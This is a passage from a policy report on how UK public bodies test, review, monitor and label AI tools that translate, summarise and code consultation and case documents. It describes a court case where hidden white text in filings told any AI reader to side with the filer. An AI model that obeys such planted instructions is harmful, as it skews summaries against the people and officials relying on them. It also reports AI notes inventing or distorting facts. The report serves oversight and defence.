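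The Department for Transport looked for such differences in the labels CAT gave to about 1,200 crowdworkers' answers to three questions. It compared F1 scores by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and first language. Together, these characteristics explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Scores were slightly higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white respondents, by less than three percentage points. They were about one point lower for people whose main language wasn't English, a difference that could easily be chance.

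These results are reassuring about the people in the sample, but it included very few people from some groups. Only seven respondents had no formal qualifications, and only 11 were aged 70 or over. All the respondents did paid online tasks in English, so they probably wrote more fluently than many people who respond to consultations. The human coders may also have misread some answers in the same way as CAT, and the comparison would not show those errors. The department checked only the mapping, but a theme list can also neglect a group's concerns.

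The Incubator for AI compared Consult's performance across groups of real respondents, but only by disability. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who didn't. Reviewers marked "None of the above" on 4.4% of responses from each group, which suggests the theme list covered both groups' responses about equally well. The rate was slightly higher, 5.8%, for people who preferred not to answer. The reviewers had seen Consult's labels, so they may have missed some errors in every group.

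Both checks also relied mainly on average scores, which can hide a problem with a single theme. If a tool often missed disabled people's comments about station lifts but handled the other 19 themes well, the average would barely change. The Department for Transport cites a study in which language models' coding errors varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed, although the pattern differed between models and themes.

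### A test protocol

A department can avoid most of these problems if it plans the test before anyone sees the tool's results.

1. **Use fresh responses.** Draw a random sample from a real consultation that the developers have not used to build or adjust the tool. Group campaign letters first and test them separately.
2. **Test the theme list first.** Ask two people who know the policy to read part of the sample and write their own list of themes before they see the tool's. People, not another model, should then decide which themes match, and officials should agree on a final list for the mapping test.
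3. **Have at least two people label the responses independently.** They should see neither the tool's labels nor each other's. A third person, who also hasn't seen the tool's labels, settles their disagreements.
4. **Set the pass mark in advance.** The evaluations of Consult cite sources that call an F1 score good if it is above 0.7, or only if it is between 0.8 and 0.9, so almost any result can sound good afterwards. A reasonable rule is that the tool must agree with each coder about as well as the coders agree with each other, and must also reach a minimum recall on every theme that could change the decision.
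5. **Report errors by theme and by group.** Give precision and recall for each theme, with the number of responses they are based on. Describe a theme or group with too few responses as untested, even if its score looks good.
6. **Show the coders the tool's labels only at the end.** They may find that the tool noticed something they had missed. Record these cases separately, and keep the original score.
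7. **Repeat the test after every change** to the model or its instructions.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling texts in several languages, followed the order in step 6, with annotators making their own judgements before they saw the model's. The model's output included some labels they had overlooked, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian comment that a dish didn't look vegetarian. A department that follows this order can learn from the tool without letting it influence the test.

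Independent labelling may take less time than expected. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, unaided annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt on one set of conversations and 72 seconds on another. At about a minute per response, two people who each labelled the same 500 responses to one question would spend about 17 hours in total, plus time to settle disagreements. A department with ten questions could begin with the two or three that matter most to the decision.

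The Department for Transport found that small changes to CAT's instructions altered its results, and it had to rewrite and re-evaluate them whenever it changed models. Such retesting is easy to neglect because a new model is usually better overall. Results can also vary between runs of the same model, so the department averaged five runs in its blind test of theme generation. A department can reuse its labelled responses for each retest, as long as it keeps them from the developers. If the developers adjust the tool to fix its mistakes on those responses, the department needs a new sample.

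## Organising human review and checking that it works

A department that has tested its tool knows roughly how often the output is wrong, but it doesn't yet know how many of those errors its reviewers will catch. Public bodies often assume that reviewers will catch nearly all of them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions about people who supervise automated systems, with cases where each proved wrong. Four of these assumptions apply directly to translations, summaries and theme labels.

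| Mistaken assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Staff are free to overrule the tool | Polish job advisers could change the category an algorithm gave a jobseeker, but some local managers discouraged or banned changes |
| Staff will try to catch errors | Many Australian welfare staff processed automated debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume |
| The output doesn't affect an expert's judgement | 27 radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong |
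| Explanations help people notice errors | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation |

Ben Green raises a more fundamental objection to relying on such oversight in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found that none of those calling for "meaningful" oversight defined it. He argues that people tend to follow bad advice from algorithms and often overrule good advice, so requiring a human reviewer mostly makes a faulty tool look safe and leads agencies to adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected.

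The rule also changes who is blamed. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to use the system.

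### When review can work

Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge who reviews a prediction has nothing to compare it with, because the event hasn't happened yet. Reviewing a translation or summary is a more realistic task than reviewing a risk score because the reviewer can compare it with the original. Anyone who reads Pashto can see, for example, that "I" has become "we". But having the original helps only if a competent person makes the comparison.

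Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that judges could consider a risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. He argues that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any decision. A summary can avoid this contradiction because it can save time for an official without changing her decision.

Green also cites some more encouraging evidence. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate, and an evaluation found that staff overrode many of its errors. So people can sometimes correct an algorithm's errors, and a public body needs to find out whether its own staff can.

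The EDPS cites research by Sterz and colleagues that sets out four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. In a UK civil service guide, *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), Government Communications similarly asks for expertise, adequate time and the authority to challenge outputs. Both lists are sensible, but neither shows that reviewers who meet the conditions will catch most errors.

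Reviewers' intentions are the hardest condition to meet, because they depend on what managers reward. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more inclined to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests first. If an asylum unit praises staff mainly for clearing cases, its reviewers will probably prioritise that over careful review.

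Green proposes that agencies should have to show that people can oversee a tool before the agencies adopt it. He would test the arrangement on ordinary people first, then on practitioners, and publish the results for democratic approval. The demand for evidence is reasonable, though requiring public approval of every summary tool may be too much. He also warns that better review could make a harmful tool harder to remove, because its defenders could point to the safeguard. To prevent this, a public body should treat reviewers' findings as evidence about the tool and decide in advance which results will lead it to stop using the tool.

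### Who does what

Review often fails because several people are vaguely responsible for it. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in 2026, Helming and Marsh recommend naming one owner for each piece of work that uses a chatbot and a different person to check it. They warn that with several reviewers, each may assume that another will catch the problem.

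For translations, summaries and theme labels, four roles are enough.

| Role | What the person needs | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | The source text, or a checked translation of it | Decide the case, and set any output aside |
| Reviewer | The language of the source, knowledge of the subject and time to compare the texts | Correct or reject any output |
| Tool owner | Seniority, a budget and access to the supplier | Change or withdraw the tool, and answer for its errors |
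| Independent checker | No responsibility for speed or savings | Test the tool and its reviewers, and suspend the tool |

The decision-maker can also be the reviewer if she understands the source. If she doesn't read the language, she needs a translator to tell her whether a sentence is right, and the translator needs her to explain whether the claim depends on it. They should discuss at least the passages that could lead to a refusal.

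Managers have to plan review time around how long the checking takes. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to compare a short translation with its source, she can check about 20 in a working day. A manager who gives her 40 has in effect decided that she will leave half of them unchecked or spend only half the time needed on each.

The owner's role is to keep responsibility from falling on the most junior person involved. When an error gets through, the owner should look for problems in how the review was set up before asking why the reviewer missed it. For example, the link to the source may have been broken, or the team may have lost its only Dari speaker.

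The owner will usually want the tool to succeed because they argued for it and promised savings. The independent checker should therefore be able to suspend the tool without the owner's agreement, and only someone senior to both should be able to reverse the suspension.

### Forming a view before seeing the output

Once the roles are clear, the next step is to decide the order of work. In many government systems, the software shows its assessment first and the official confirms or changes it, so she never has to say what she would have concluded alone.

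Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, compared showing people an AI assessment before and after they made their own judgement. In one experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave its own assessment, which matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants saw the assessment before judging, and the others saw it afterwards. Across this experiment and a second one, wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly when they saw them before judging.

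Agudo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, those who answered before seeing its suggestion did better than those who saw it first, though the suggestion still influenced them. In the other, participants estimated whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The most accurate participants gave one estimate before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards. They did better than people who never saw the algorithm's estimate, which suggests that asking people for their own estimate first can limit deference without losing the benefit of the tool.

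A reviewer doesn't always have to do the whole task before seeing the AI's output. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult items, of which the AI had got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the AI's answers made people much more accurate on the items it had got right, but gave them no meaningful help on those it had got wrong. Other participants answered smaller questions without seeing the AI's answers, and their results did not show the same imbalance. For a case summary, a reviewer could answer a few questions from the transcript, such as who came to the house and when, and then compare her answers with the summary.

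The extra time needed for review depends on what reviewers would otherwise have done. Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that radiologists who made a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice took no longer overall, though they rated the advice as less useful. But a radiologist has to look at the scan anyway. An official who would have read only the summary will take much longer if she must read the transcript first, but a real check requires that extra time.

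Reviewers can also become too attached to their own first answer. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a procedure for checking AI advice one step at a time. The procedure helped with difficult tasks where the advice was misleading, but people who made a mistake at one of the steps could then reject good advice. A reviewer whose view differs from the output should therefore reread the source before deciding which is right.

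Warning staff that the AI makes mistakes takes much less effort than changing the order in which they work, but it seems to do little while a wrong answer is on the screen. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment in which participants classified samples made up of dark and light cells. On the samples where a simulated AI gave wrong advice, people working alone made errors 4% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw the advice and 32% for those who had also received a warning. The warning made more difference in a later phase, when the error rates for similar samples were 24% without it and 15% with it. A warning may therefore help people avoid learning the tool's mistakes, but it isn't a substitute for changing that order.

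### Checking every output or a sample

Forming a view first protects a case only if someone reviews that case. Reviewing a transcript without the Home Office's tool took 72 minutes. At that rate, having a second person review 1,000 case summaries a month would take 1,200 hours, which few departments would pay for.

Checking a sample is cheaper than checking every case, but it protects only the people whose cases are sampled. Reviewers who check a random 10% of cases can correct about 10% of the errors at most, even if they catch every error they see. The European Data Protection Supervisor adds that sampling often finds mistakes after the decision has taken effect, and can miss problems that affect a small group.

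A risk-based sample catches more errors than a random one of the same size if the department can predict where errors will be. Suppose half of all errors occur in a fifth of the summaries, such as those of very long interviews. Reviewing that fifth could correct up to half the errors. But the prediction may be wrong, and nobody will find out if reviewers never check the summaries they consider safe. The department therefore also needs a random sample, and should use only that sample to estimate the overall error rate.

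| Arrangement | Effect on deference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view, then see the output | Reduces it in several experiments | Someone must work from the source first |
| See the output, then check every case | Leaves reviewers exposed to anchoring | Large workload, and attention falls when errors are rare |
| Check a risk-based sample | None in the cases outside the sample | Errors outside the sample reach the decision |

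Researchers do not appear to have compared full review with sampling in a trial, so the choice still depends on how serious an error would be and whether anyone could undo it. If a critical error is possible, the decision-maker should form her own view from the source in every case, and an independent checker should review a small random sample of cases to see whether this is working.

Two reviewers can catch more errors than one if they work separately. Suppose each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated. Together they would miss 40% of 40%, or 16%. If the second reviewer sees that the first has approved the text and simply agrees, the pair would still miss 40%. The EDPS describes both versions of this "four-eyes principle" and notes that separate, simultaneous review limits the influence of the first judgement.

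### What review times can reveal

Many managers will look at speed first, because the software records it automatically. When the Incubator for AI evaluated Consult on the disability benefits consultation, it found that reviewers took a median of 19 seconds to check the themes on a response, and spent less than a minute on 78% of responses. Most of the responses were short, so these times don't necessarily mean that the reviewers were careless.

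| Time on the response | Average length | Average number of theme changes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 14 words | 0.40 |
| 10–20 seconds | 33 words | 0.53 |
| 30–40 seconds | 52 words | 0.69 |
| Over 60 seconds | 70 words | 0.72 |

At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read about 75 words in 19 seconds. Reviewers generally had time to read the responses, and even the fastest reviews included some changes. Reviewers also spent longer on longer responses, which the Incubator for AI takes as a sign that they gave complex answers enough time.

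In 15 seconds, a reviewer can read 33 words and confirm that the two ticked themes fit, but to find a missing theme she also has to consider the rest of the list. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, annotators who saw no suggested labels took 54 seconds to choose from 20. The comparison is rough because the excerpts were different, and review times can't show what reviewers were thinking about. Still, the difference suggests that Consult's reviewers were mostly checking the labels they saw.

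The measurement is also imprecise. The Incubator for AI timed the gap between a reviewer first seeing one response and first seeing the next, so a phone call in between counts as review time. The gap is therefore the most time the reviewer can have spent on the first response, and a long gap is very weak evidence of how much work they did.

A reviewer can't check an asylum summary against a 15,000-word transcript in 19 seconds. A department can work out the shortest plausible review time for each kind of document and look into reviews that take less. It shouldn't make that time a target, because staff could meet it by leaving the document open on screen without reading it.

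### Reading the other indicators

The *amendment rate* is the share of outputs that reviewers change. An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Agudo and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 3.2% among officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, which estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. In the main round of the benefits consultation, reviewers changed Consult's themes on 27% of responses.

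None of these figures shows whether the reviewers did a good job. A rate of 3% could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people may agree with an AI because they relied on it or because they reached the same view themselves. There is some reason for concern about RisCanvi, because only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. That is not conclusive, since officials may reasonably take precautions against a serious crime that probably won't happen.

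Green rightly argues that a tool needing constant correction should be improved or withdrawn, and so objects to some guidance that treats frequent disagreement with the tool's output as proof of meaningful review. A department shouldn't set a quota for amendments, because reviewers could meet it with trivial changes to punctuation.

The *source-opening rate* is the share of outputs for which the reviewer opened the original. It is most useful when it is low. If reviewers approved 30% of summaries without opening the transcript, and had no other copy, they didn't check those summaries against it. Even a rate of 100% doesn't show that reviewers checked the summaries, because they may have opened the transcripts without reading them.

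To learn whether reviewers notice errors, the checker has to know where some errors are. Airport security staff regularly see fake weapons that software adds to X-ray images, and they find out immediately whether they missed one. The EDPS suggests that similar tests could keep reviewers of automated systems alert. A public body could take closed cases, put one realistic error into each AI translation or summary, and mix these cases with current work.

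Staff should know that such tests happen, and the system must prevent a test case from producing a real letter. The checker should also include some correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 75%, but with so few tests the true rate could be between about 60% and 86%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

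*Independent repeat work* is the best check and the most expensive. A qualified person does the task again from the source without seeing the machine's output, and the checker compares the two results. A third person has to decide which differences matter, because not every difference is an error. When two reviewers corrected Consult's labels on the same responses, they chose identical themes only 65% of the time.

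Comparing these repeats with the amendment rate shows how well review is working. Suppose blind repeats show that 8% of the tool's outputs are wrong, while reviewers amend 2%. In 1,000 outputs, that is 80 errors and 20 amendments. Even if every amendment corrected a real error, reviewers missed 60 of the 80 errors. If half the amendments only improved the style, they missed 70.

The checker has to compare the repeats with the outputs as they were before review. If the 8% were errors that remained after review, the original total would be up to 10%, and reviewers would have caught at most a fifth. If the 8% came from a sample of 200 repeats, the true rate could be between about 5% and 13%. Reviewers would then have caught at most 40% of errors at the lower rate and 16% at the higher one, so they would be missing most errors in either case.

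As in a pre-launch test, a run of clean checks does not prove that critical errors are absent. If 1% of outputs contained a critical error, the chance of finding none in 300 random checks would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A system that passes all 300 checks could therefore still have an error rate of about 1%, which at 12,000 outputs a year would mean about 120 outputs with critical errors.

### A monthly monitoring plan

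Suppose a department produces 1,000 case summaries a month. Its independent checker could do the following:

1. **Review the logs for every case.** Compare amendment rates, source openings and review times between teams and types of case. Check whether corrections differ by applicants' nationality or ethnicity, as Green recommends for detecting racial disparities.
2. **Repeat 50 randomly chosen cases.** An experienced official lists the important facts from each transcript before she sees the summary. After six months, the department will have 300 random checks.
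3. **Give reviewers 20 test cases.** Put a known error in most of them, and tell reviewers the results straight away.
4. **Look at the cases most likely to go wrong.** These include complaints, successful appeals, very long interviews and languages that are new to the team. Keep these results separate from the random sample.
5. **Hold a meeting and make a decision.** The owner, the checker and at least one reviewer agree whether to continue, change or suspend the tool, and who will do what by when.

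The meeting can be short. The team behind Assist, an AI tool that communications staff use in more than 200 UK government organisations, meets for 45 minutes every fortnight to discuss risks, according to Government Communications. Each member is responsible for one type of risk.

At 72 minutes per transcript, the 50 repeats take 60 hours. Comparing them with the summaries might take another 12 hours, and the 20 test cases about 16, for a total of 88. If the tool saves 23 minutes per case, it saves about 383 hours a month, so these checks would use just under a quarter of the time saved. A department that can't spare that time should use the tool for fewer kinds of case.

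The plan is easy to adapt. For translations, a qualified translator does the repeats, and the department needs separate results for each language. Consultations are temporary, so their checks should follow the stages of the analysis instead of the calendar.

### When to suspend the tool

The department should set its triggers before the first monthly results arrive, because people find reasons to continue once they depend on a tool.

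| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A critical error in a translation passes review and reaches a decision | Stop using the tool for evidence in that language, and correct the decision |
| Two or more critical errors in a month's 50 random summaries | Suspend summaries for the affected type of case, or for all cases if there is no pattern |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 70% of planted errors over two months | Stop relying on their review until the checker finds out why |
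| No qualified reviewer is available | Stop the uses that need that reviewer |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Suspend the tool until it passes a new test |

These limits are examples, and each will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. If 1% of summaries contain a critical error, a sample of 50 has about a 9% chance of including two or more, so the department would suspend the tool roughly once a year. If 5% do, it would find at least two in about 72% of months. A department that considers even 1% too high should suspend the tool after a single critical error and accept more interruptions.

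The rule for summaries is less strict than the rule for translations only because the decision-maker also reads the whole transcript. If the logs show that she doesn't, the translation rule should apply to summaries too.

Suspending a tool is practical only if staff can still work without it. The department should keep its contracts with translators and let officials decide some cases each month without summaries. Those cases also give the checker a comparison group. Government Communications recommends planning for periods without AI and regularly comparing AI-assisted decisions with decisions people make alone.

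After suspending the tool, the checker should review earlier decisions that may contain the same error, starting with those that harmed someone. Fixing the software does not help an applicant it has already misrepresented. The tool can return to use after it passes a test on fresh cases, and someone other than the owner should approve this.

### When to test again

When the model or its instructions change, the institution needs to repeat the pre-launch tests and test the reviewers again. Reviewers may have got used to checking dates because the old model confused them. If the new model gets dates right but omits relatives, that habit won't catch its errors. The count of error-free checks also has to restart, because 300 clean results from the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

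The cases can change even when the software stays the same. A conflict may bring applicants from a country that was rare in the original test, or a new interview form may put important answers in a different place. A department could require a new test when any language or type of case doubles its share of the work, or when officials start using the output for a different kind of decision.

The extra check after the benefits consultation closed was a retest of this kind. Consult's F1 score on those 3,400 responses was 0.849, slightly higher than in the main round, but the reviewers could again see its labels. To find out whether the late responses raised new points, someone would have had to read a sample without seeing the labels and write down the themes.

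## Labels, source links and records

A reviewer who has compared a summary with its source knows which parts she checked and which she only skimmed, but the next person to use the summary usually doesn't. An official pastes two paragraphs into a briefing, another office quotes the briefing in a letter, and by then nothing on the page shows that software wrote the words. Readers now have more reason to trust the text because it seems to come from a colleague, even though it is no more accurate.

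### How an AI note becomes the record

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, studied AI note-taking in social work, where transcription tools record a conversation and turn it into a case note or another official document. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* is the transcript of a February 2026 webinar in which Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the findings.

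Most of the social workers valued the tools. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved only two or three minutes here and there. But even enthusiasts had seen errors. One note reported suicidal ideation, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker removed the claim before the note reached the council's system, and told the researchers it "could have had implications further on down the road" if left in, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

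Suppose the claim had stayed in. It might have travelled like this:

| Document | Wording | Apparent origin |
|---|---|---|
| AI note | "Client reported suicidal thoughts" | Software, working from a recording |
| Council's case system | "Client reported suicidal thoughts" | The social worker |
| Letter from a health service | "Records show a history of suicidal thoughts" | The council's records |
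| Statement for a court | "Two agencies have recorded suicidal thoughts" | Two separate sources |

By the last row, one invented sentence looks like agreement between two agencies, although nobody lied. The health service quoted a council record, which is normally sensible, and the person who wrote the court statement counted the agencies correctly. To discover the mistake, someone would need a reason to trace the claim back through three documents to the recording.

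The checks that should stop such a claim vary widely. Some social workers told the researchers that they checked every note line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the note into the council's system. None reported uncorrected errors in their own records, but some had seen them in colleagues' records. Errors that reached a child's file included wrong names and a conversation about somebody's cat.

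The interviews show that errors reach official files, but not how often. Bruff said the frequency is hard to establish because councils mostly evaluate how much time the tools save. It is also unclear whether the old notes were better. Parker (2026), an associate director of the institute, accepts in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools may produce notes as good as a stretched social worker's own, or better. But a social worker who wrote a sentence herself can often explain where it came from, and her mistakes stay in her own cases. Parker reports that 85 local authorities used one of these tools last year, so a fault in it could affect people across the country.

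Readers often can't recognise an AI note by its appearance. Some tools format their documents to fit public bodies' existing systems, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, said in the webinar that his staff must edit every note and take ownership of it before they copy it into the case system. Managers also check that the records are personal to the child or family and don't look as though AI produced them. This should improve the records, because social workers in the study complained of stiff and sometimes dehumanising language. But it also removes any remaining sign that software wrote the first draft, so the file has to record this elsewhere.

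AI tools that take notes for doctors create similar records. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* describes how their notes become part of a patient's long-term medical record and influence later treatment.

An error can do harm even if the tool invents nothing. Sleep, Maitra and colleagues report in *AI is being used in social services* that a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft documents, and it described a doll used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy". Anyone who read only that description would have mistaken evidence of possible abuse for ordinary play. The state's information commissioner then banned generative AI in child protection.

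### What survives three tools

A text can also lose content as it passes from one tool to the next. Suppose a witness statement in Pashto makes 100 material points. A translation tool keeps 95 of them. A summary tool keeps 95% of those, which leaves about 90, and an extraction tool that lists the arguments for the decision-maker keeps 95% of what remains:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

About 86 of the 100 points reach the decision-maker. For a shorter statement with 12 material points, the chance that all 12 reach the decision-maker falls from 54% with one such tool to 16% with three.

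A reviewer who checks the final list against the summary can find only the four or five points the extraction tool lost, because the other ten were already missing from the summary.

The calculation assumes that the tools lose points independently. If all three tend to drop the same kind of point, such as a passing remark, the losses overlap and as many as 95 points could remain. But one tool's mistake can also make the next tool more likely to err. If the translation turns a clear threat into a vague phrase, the summary tool is less likely to keep it, and fewer than 86 points may remain. A department that tests each tool separately on clean text will miss this effect, so it should also test the whole chain, from the original statement to the final list.

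The 86% figure covers only omissions. A tool can also add something false, like the suicidal ideation in the social worker's note, and the next tool will treat it as part of the source.

### What to put on a label

A useful label gives the source and a link to it, the tool and its version, the date, who checked what, any known gaps and the permitted use. For a translation, it should also identify the authentic version if there is one.

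Suppose a social worker has an AI summary of a home visit. A poor label would be:

> AI-generated. May contain errors. Reviewed by a social worker.

All of this is true, but it would be equally true of almost any other summary in the system. "Reviewed" could mean an hour with the recording or two minutes without it. A better label for the same summary would be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Audio of the home visit on 3 September 2026, 52 minutes, file HV-1182 (linked) |
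| Tool | Notetaker 4.2, home visit template |
| Created | 3 September 2026 |
| Checked | R. Mistry compared the statements about health and safety with the audio on 4 September. Nobody has checked the rest |
| Known gaps | The grandmother spoke Polish from minute 31 to minute 36, and the summary leaves this out |
| Permitted use | Planning the next visit. Use the audio for decisions about care and for court documents |

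A manager deciding whether the child can stay with her grandmother would learn nothing useful from the poor label. The better label shows that the grandmother's own words are missing and where to find them.

Staff won't fill in six boxes for every summary, but the software can enter the source, tool, version and date, and the team can set the permitted use once for each kind of summary. The reviewer then adds only what she checked and any gaps she noticed, which should take about a minute. The label should read "Not checked" until she makes her entry, because a default of "Reviewed" would stay in place even if she did nothing. The file number matters as much as the link, since a link stops working when someone prints the page or sends it to an office without access to the system.

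### Whether labels change what readers do

Experiments give little reason to expect that an "AI-generated" label will make readers more careful. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment with 1,601 American adults. Each participant read a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

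The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, yet their support changed by almost the same amount as it did among people who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about two of the ten points. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

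The experiment differs from an official's work. The label described the AI as an expert, which may have reassured readers. The researchers had also corrected any factual errors in the messages, so readers who ignored the label weren't overlooking false statements. An official reading a case summary needs to notice specific mistakes, and the experiment didn't test whether a label helps with that.

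Other studies have found that AI labels affect people's judgments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author instead of a person. In another study, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use or share its advice. Asking staff whether a label makes them more cautious is therefore a poor way to test whether it does.

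Warnings can even reassure people. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) asked 52 people to rate short pieces of advice about money, health and AI, with a disclaimer in different positions or none at all. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and people rated their own reactions. Participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the most influential version, so the ratings can't have measured the disclaimer's effect very well.

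The evidence for source links is stronger. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing people sources made them rely more on a model's correct answers and less on its wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on correct answers more than sources did, but the paper also cites earlier research in which explanations increased trust whether or not it was warranted. Unlike a general warning, which only raises vague doubt, a source gives readers something to check the answer against.

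A department can test its labels by planting the same error in two sets of summaries, one with a short warning and the other with a full label and source link. If readers open the source and correct the error equally often in both sets, the full label isn't making them more careful. The label may still be worth keeping because the department can use the file number on it to find every document that copied a faulty summary.

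### Keeping a record that someone can check

Public bodies should keep the source exactly as it arrived, because software may read something in it that an official can't see. In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, Hopkins describes a Connecticut case, *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, in which a man representing himself hid tiny white text on the white background of his court filings. Most of it was instructions for any AI system reading the document to agree with him. The court wasn't using AI, so the trick failed. If an official prints such a document and deletes the original file, nobody can later explain why a summary of it was so favourable.

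The source for a conversation is its recording. A council that deletes the audio as soon as the social worker approves the note can't settle a later dispute about what a child said. Recordings that cover people's homes and health are sensitive, so councils also have a good reason not to keep them forever. A reasonable compromise is to keep the audio for as long as someone can challenge the decision, and to limit access to the people who need it.

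The file should also include the tool's unedited output, so that a manager can compare it with the approved version and see what the reviewer changed.

Approval should apply to one version only. Hopkins describes another case, *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, in which a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had removed invented legal authorities from an AI draft. The uncorrected draft reached the court anyway. Software can calculate a short code from the approved text. Changing even a comma produces a different code, so the system can prevent this mistake by refusing to send any version whose code doesn't match.

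The approver's name should come from their login, since anyone can type a name. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, also in Hopkins's article, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had never worked on them. The lawyers on the other side obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. They could not have established this by rereading the filed transcripts.

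Staff should mark any passage they copy from an AI output. A short note in the text is enough, such as "from AI summary HV-1182, not checked against the audio". The note looks untidy in a briefing, and people will be tempted to delete it. They can honestly remove it once they have checked the passage against the source and cited the source instead.

Decisions should always cite the source text. "Records show that the mother refused help" doesn't identify which record supports the claim. "At minute 14, the mother said she would accept help after the summer" lets the reader check the source, and the official who wrote it probably noticed that the mother hadn't refused help. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (Zaghouani, 2026) similarly recommends that users of software that summarises public debate be able to trace each output to the relevant passages, and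 that they treat it as a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

### Public registers

Labels help only people who can see the file, so everyone else needs another way to find out which tools a public body uses. The UK government publishes descriptions of such tools under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS).

DSIT's entry for Consult, dated 14 May 2025, names the team responsible and the model, GPT-4o, and describes each step of the analysis, the risks and the role of civil servants. It also includes test results that outsiders can assess. Two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a more senior adviser supplied the reference answers. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, while the two policy advisers matched them 70–73% of the time. DSIT concluded that Consult did worse than one adviser and about as well as the other,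 but on these figures both advisers did better.

The same entry shows how quickly such information can go out of date. Its May 2025 description gives Consult's phase as "pre-deployment", with a limited number of test users. Consult has since sorted more than 50,000 responses for the water review, so anyone relying on that description would badly underestimate how widely the government uses the tool. A department should update its entry whenever it changes the model, starts a new use or publishes a new test.

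DSIT also states that Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions. People who want to complain about how a department handled their response must use that department's normal procedure. But the entry describes the tool in general, so a person can't find out from the entry whether Consult filed her objection under the wrong theme.

The Open Rights Group reported on 2 June 2026 that neither of the Home Office's asylum tools was in the ATRS register. It also said the department had published no data protection or equality assessment for either tool and had refused to disclose the instructions it gives the summary tool. Either tool could be added to the register at any time, so it is worth searching for both before relying on their absence.

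One plausible reason to keep the exact instructions secret is that people who knew them could word their evidence to influence the summary. That doesn't justify withholding the tool's purpose, its model, the checks on its output or its error rate. The instructions may also matter to an applicant, for example if they tell the model to look only for inconsistencies in her account. An independent inspector could read the full instructions even if the public can't.

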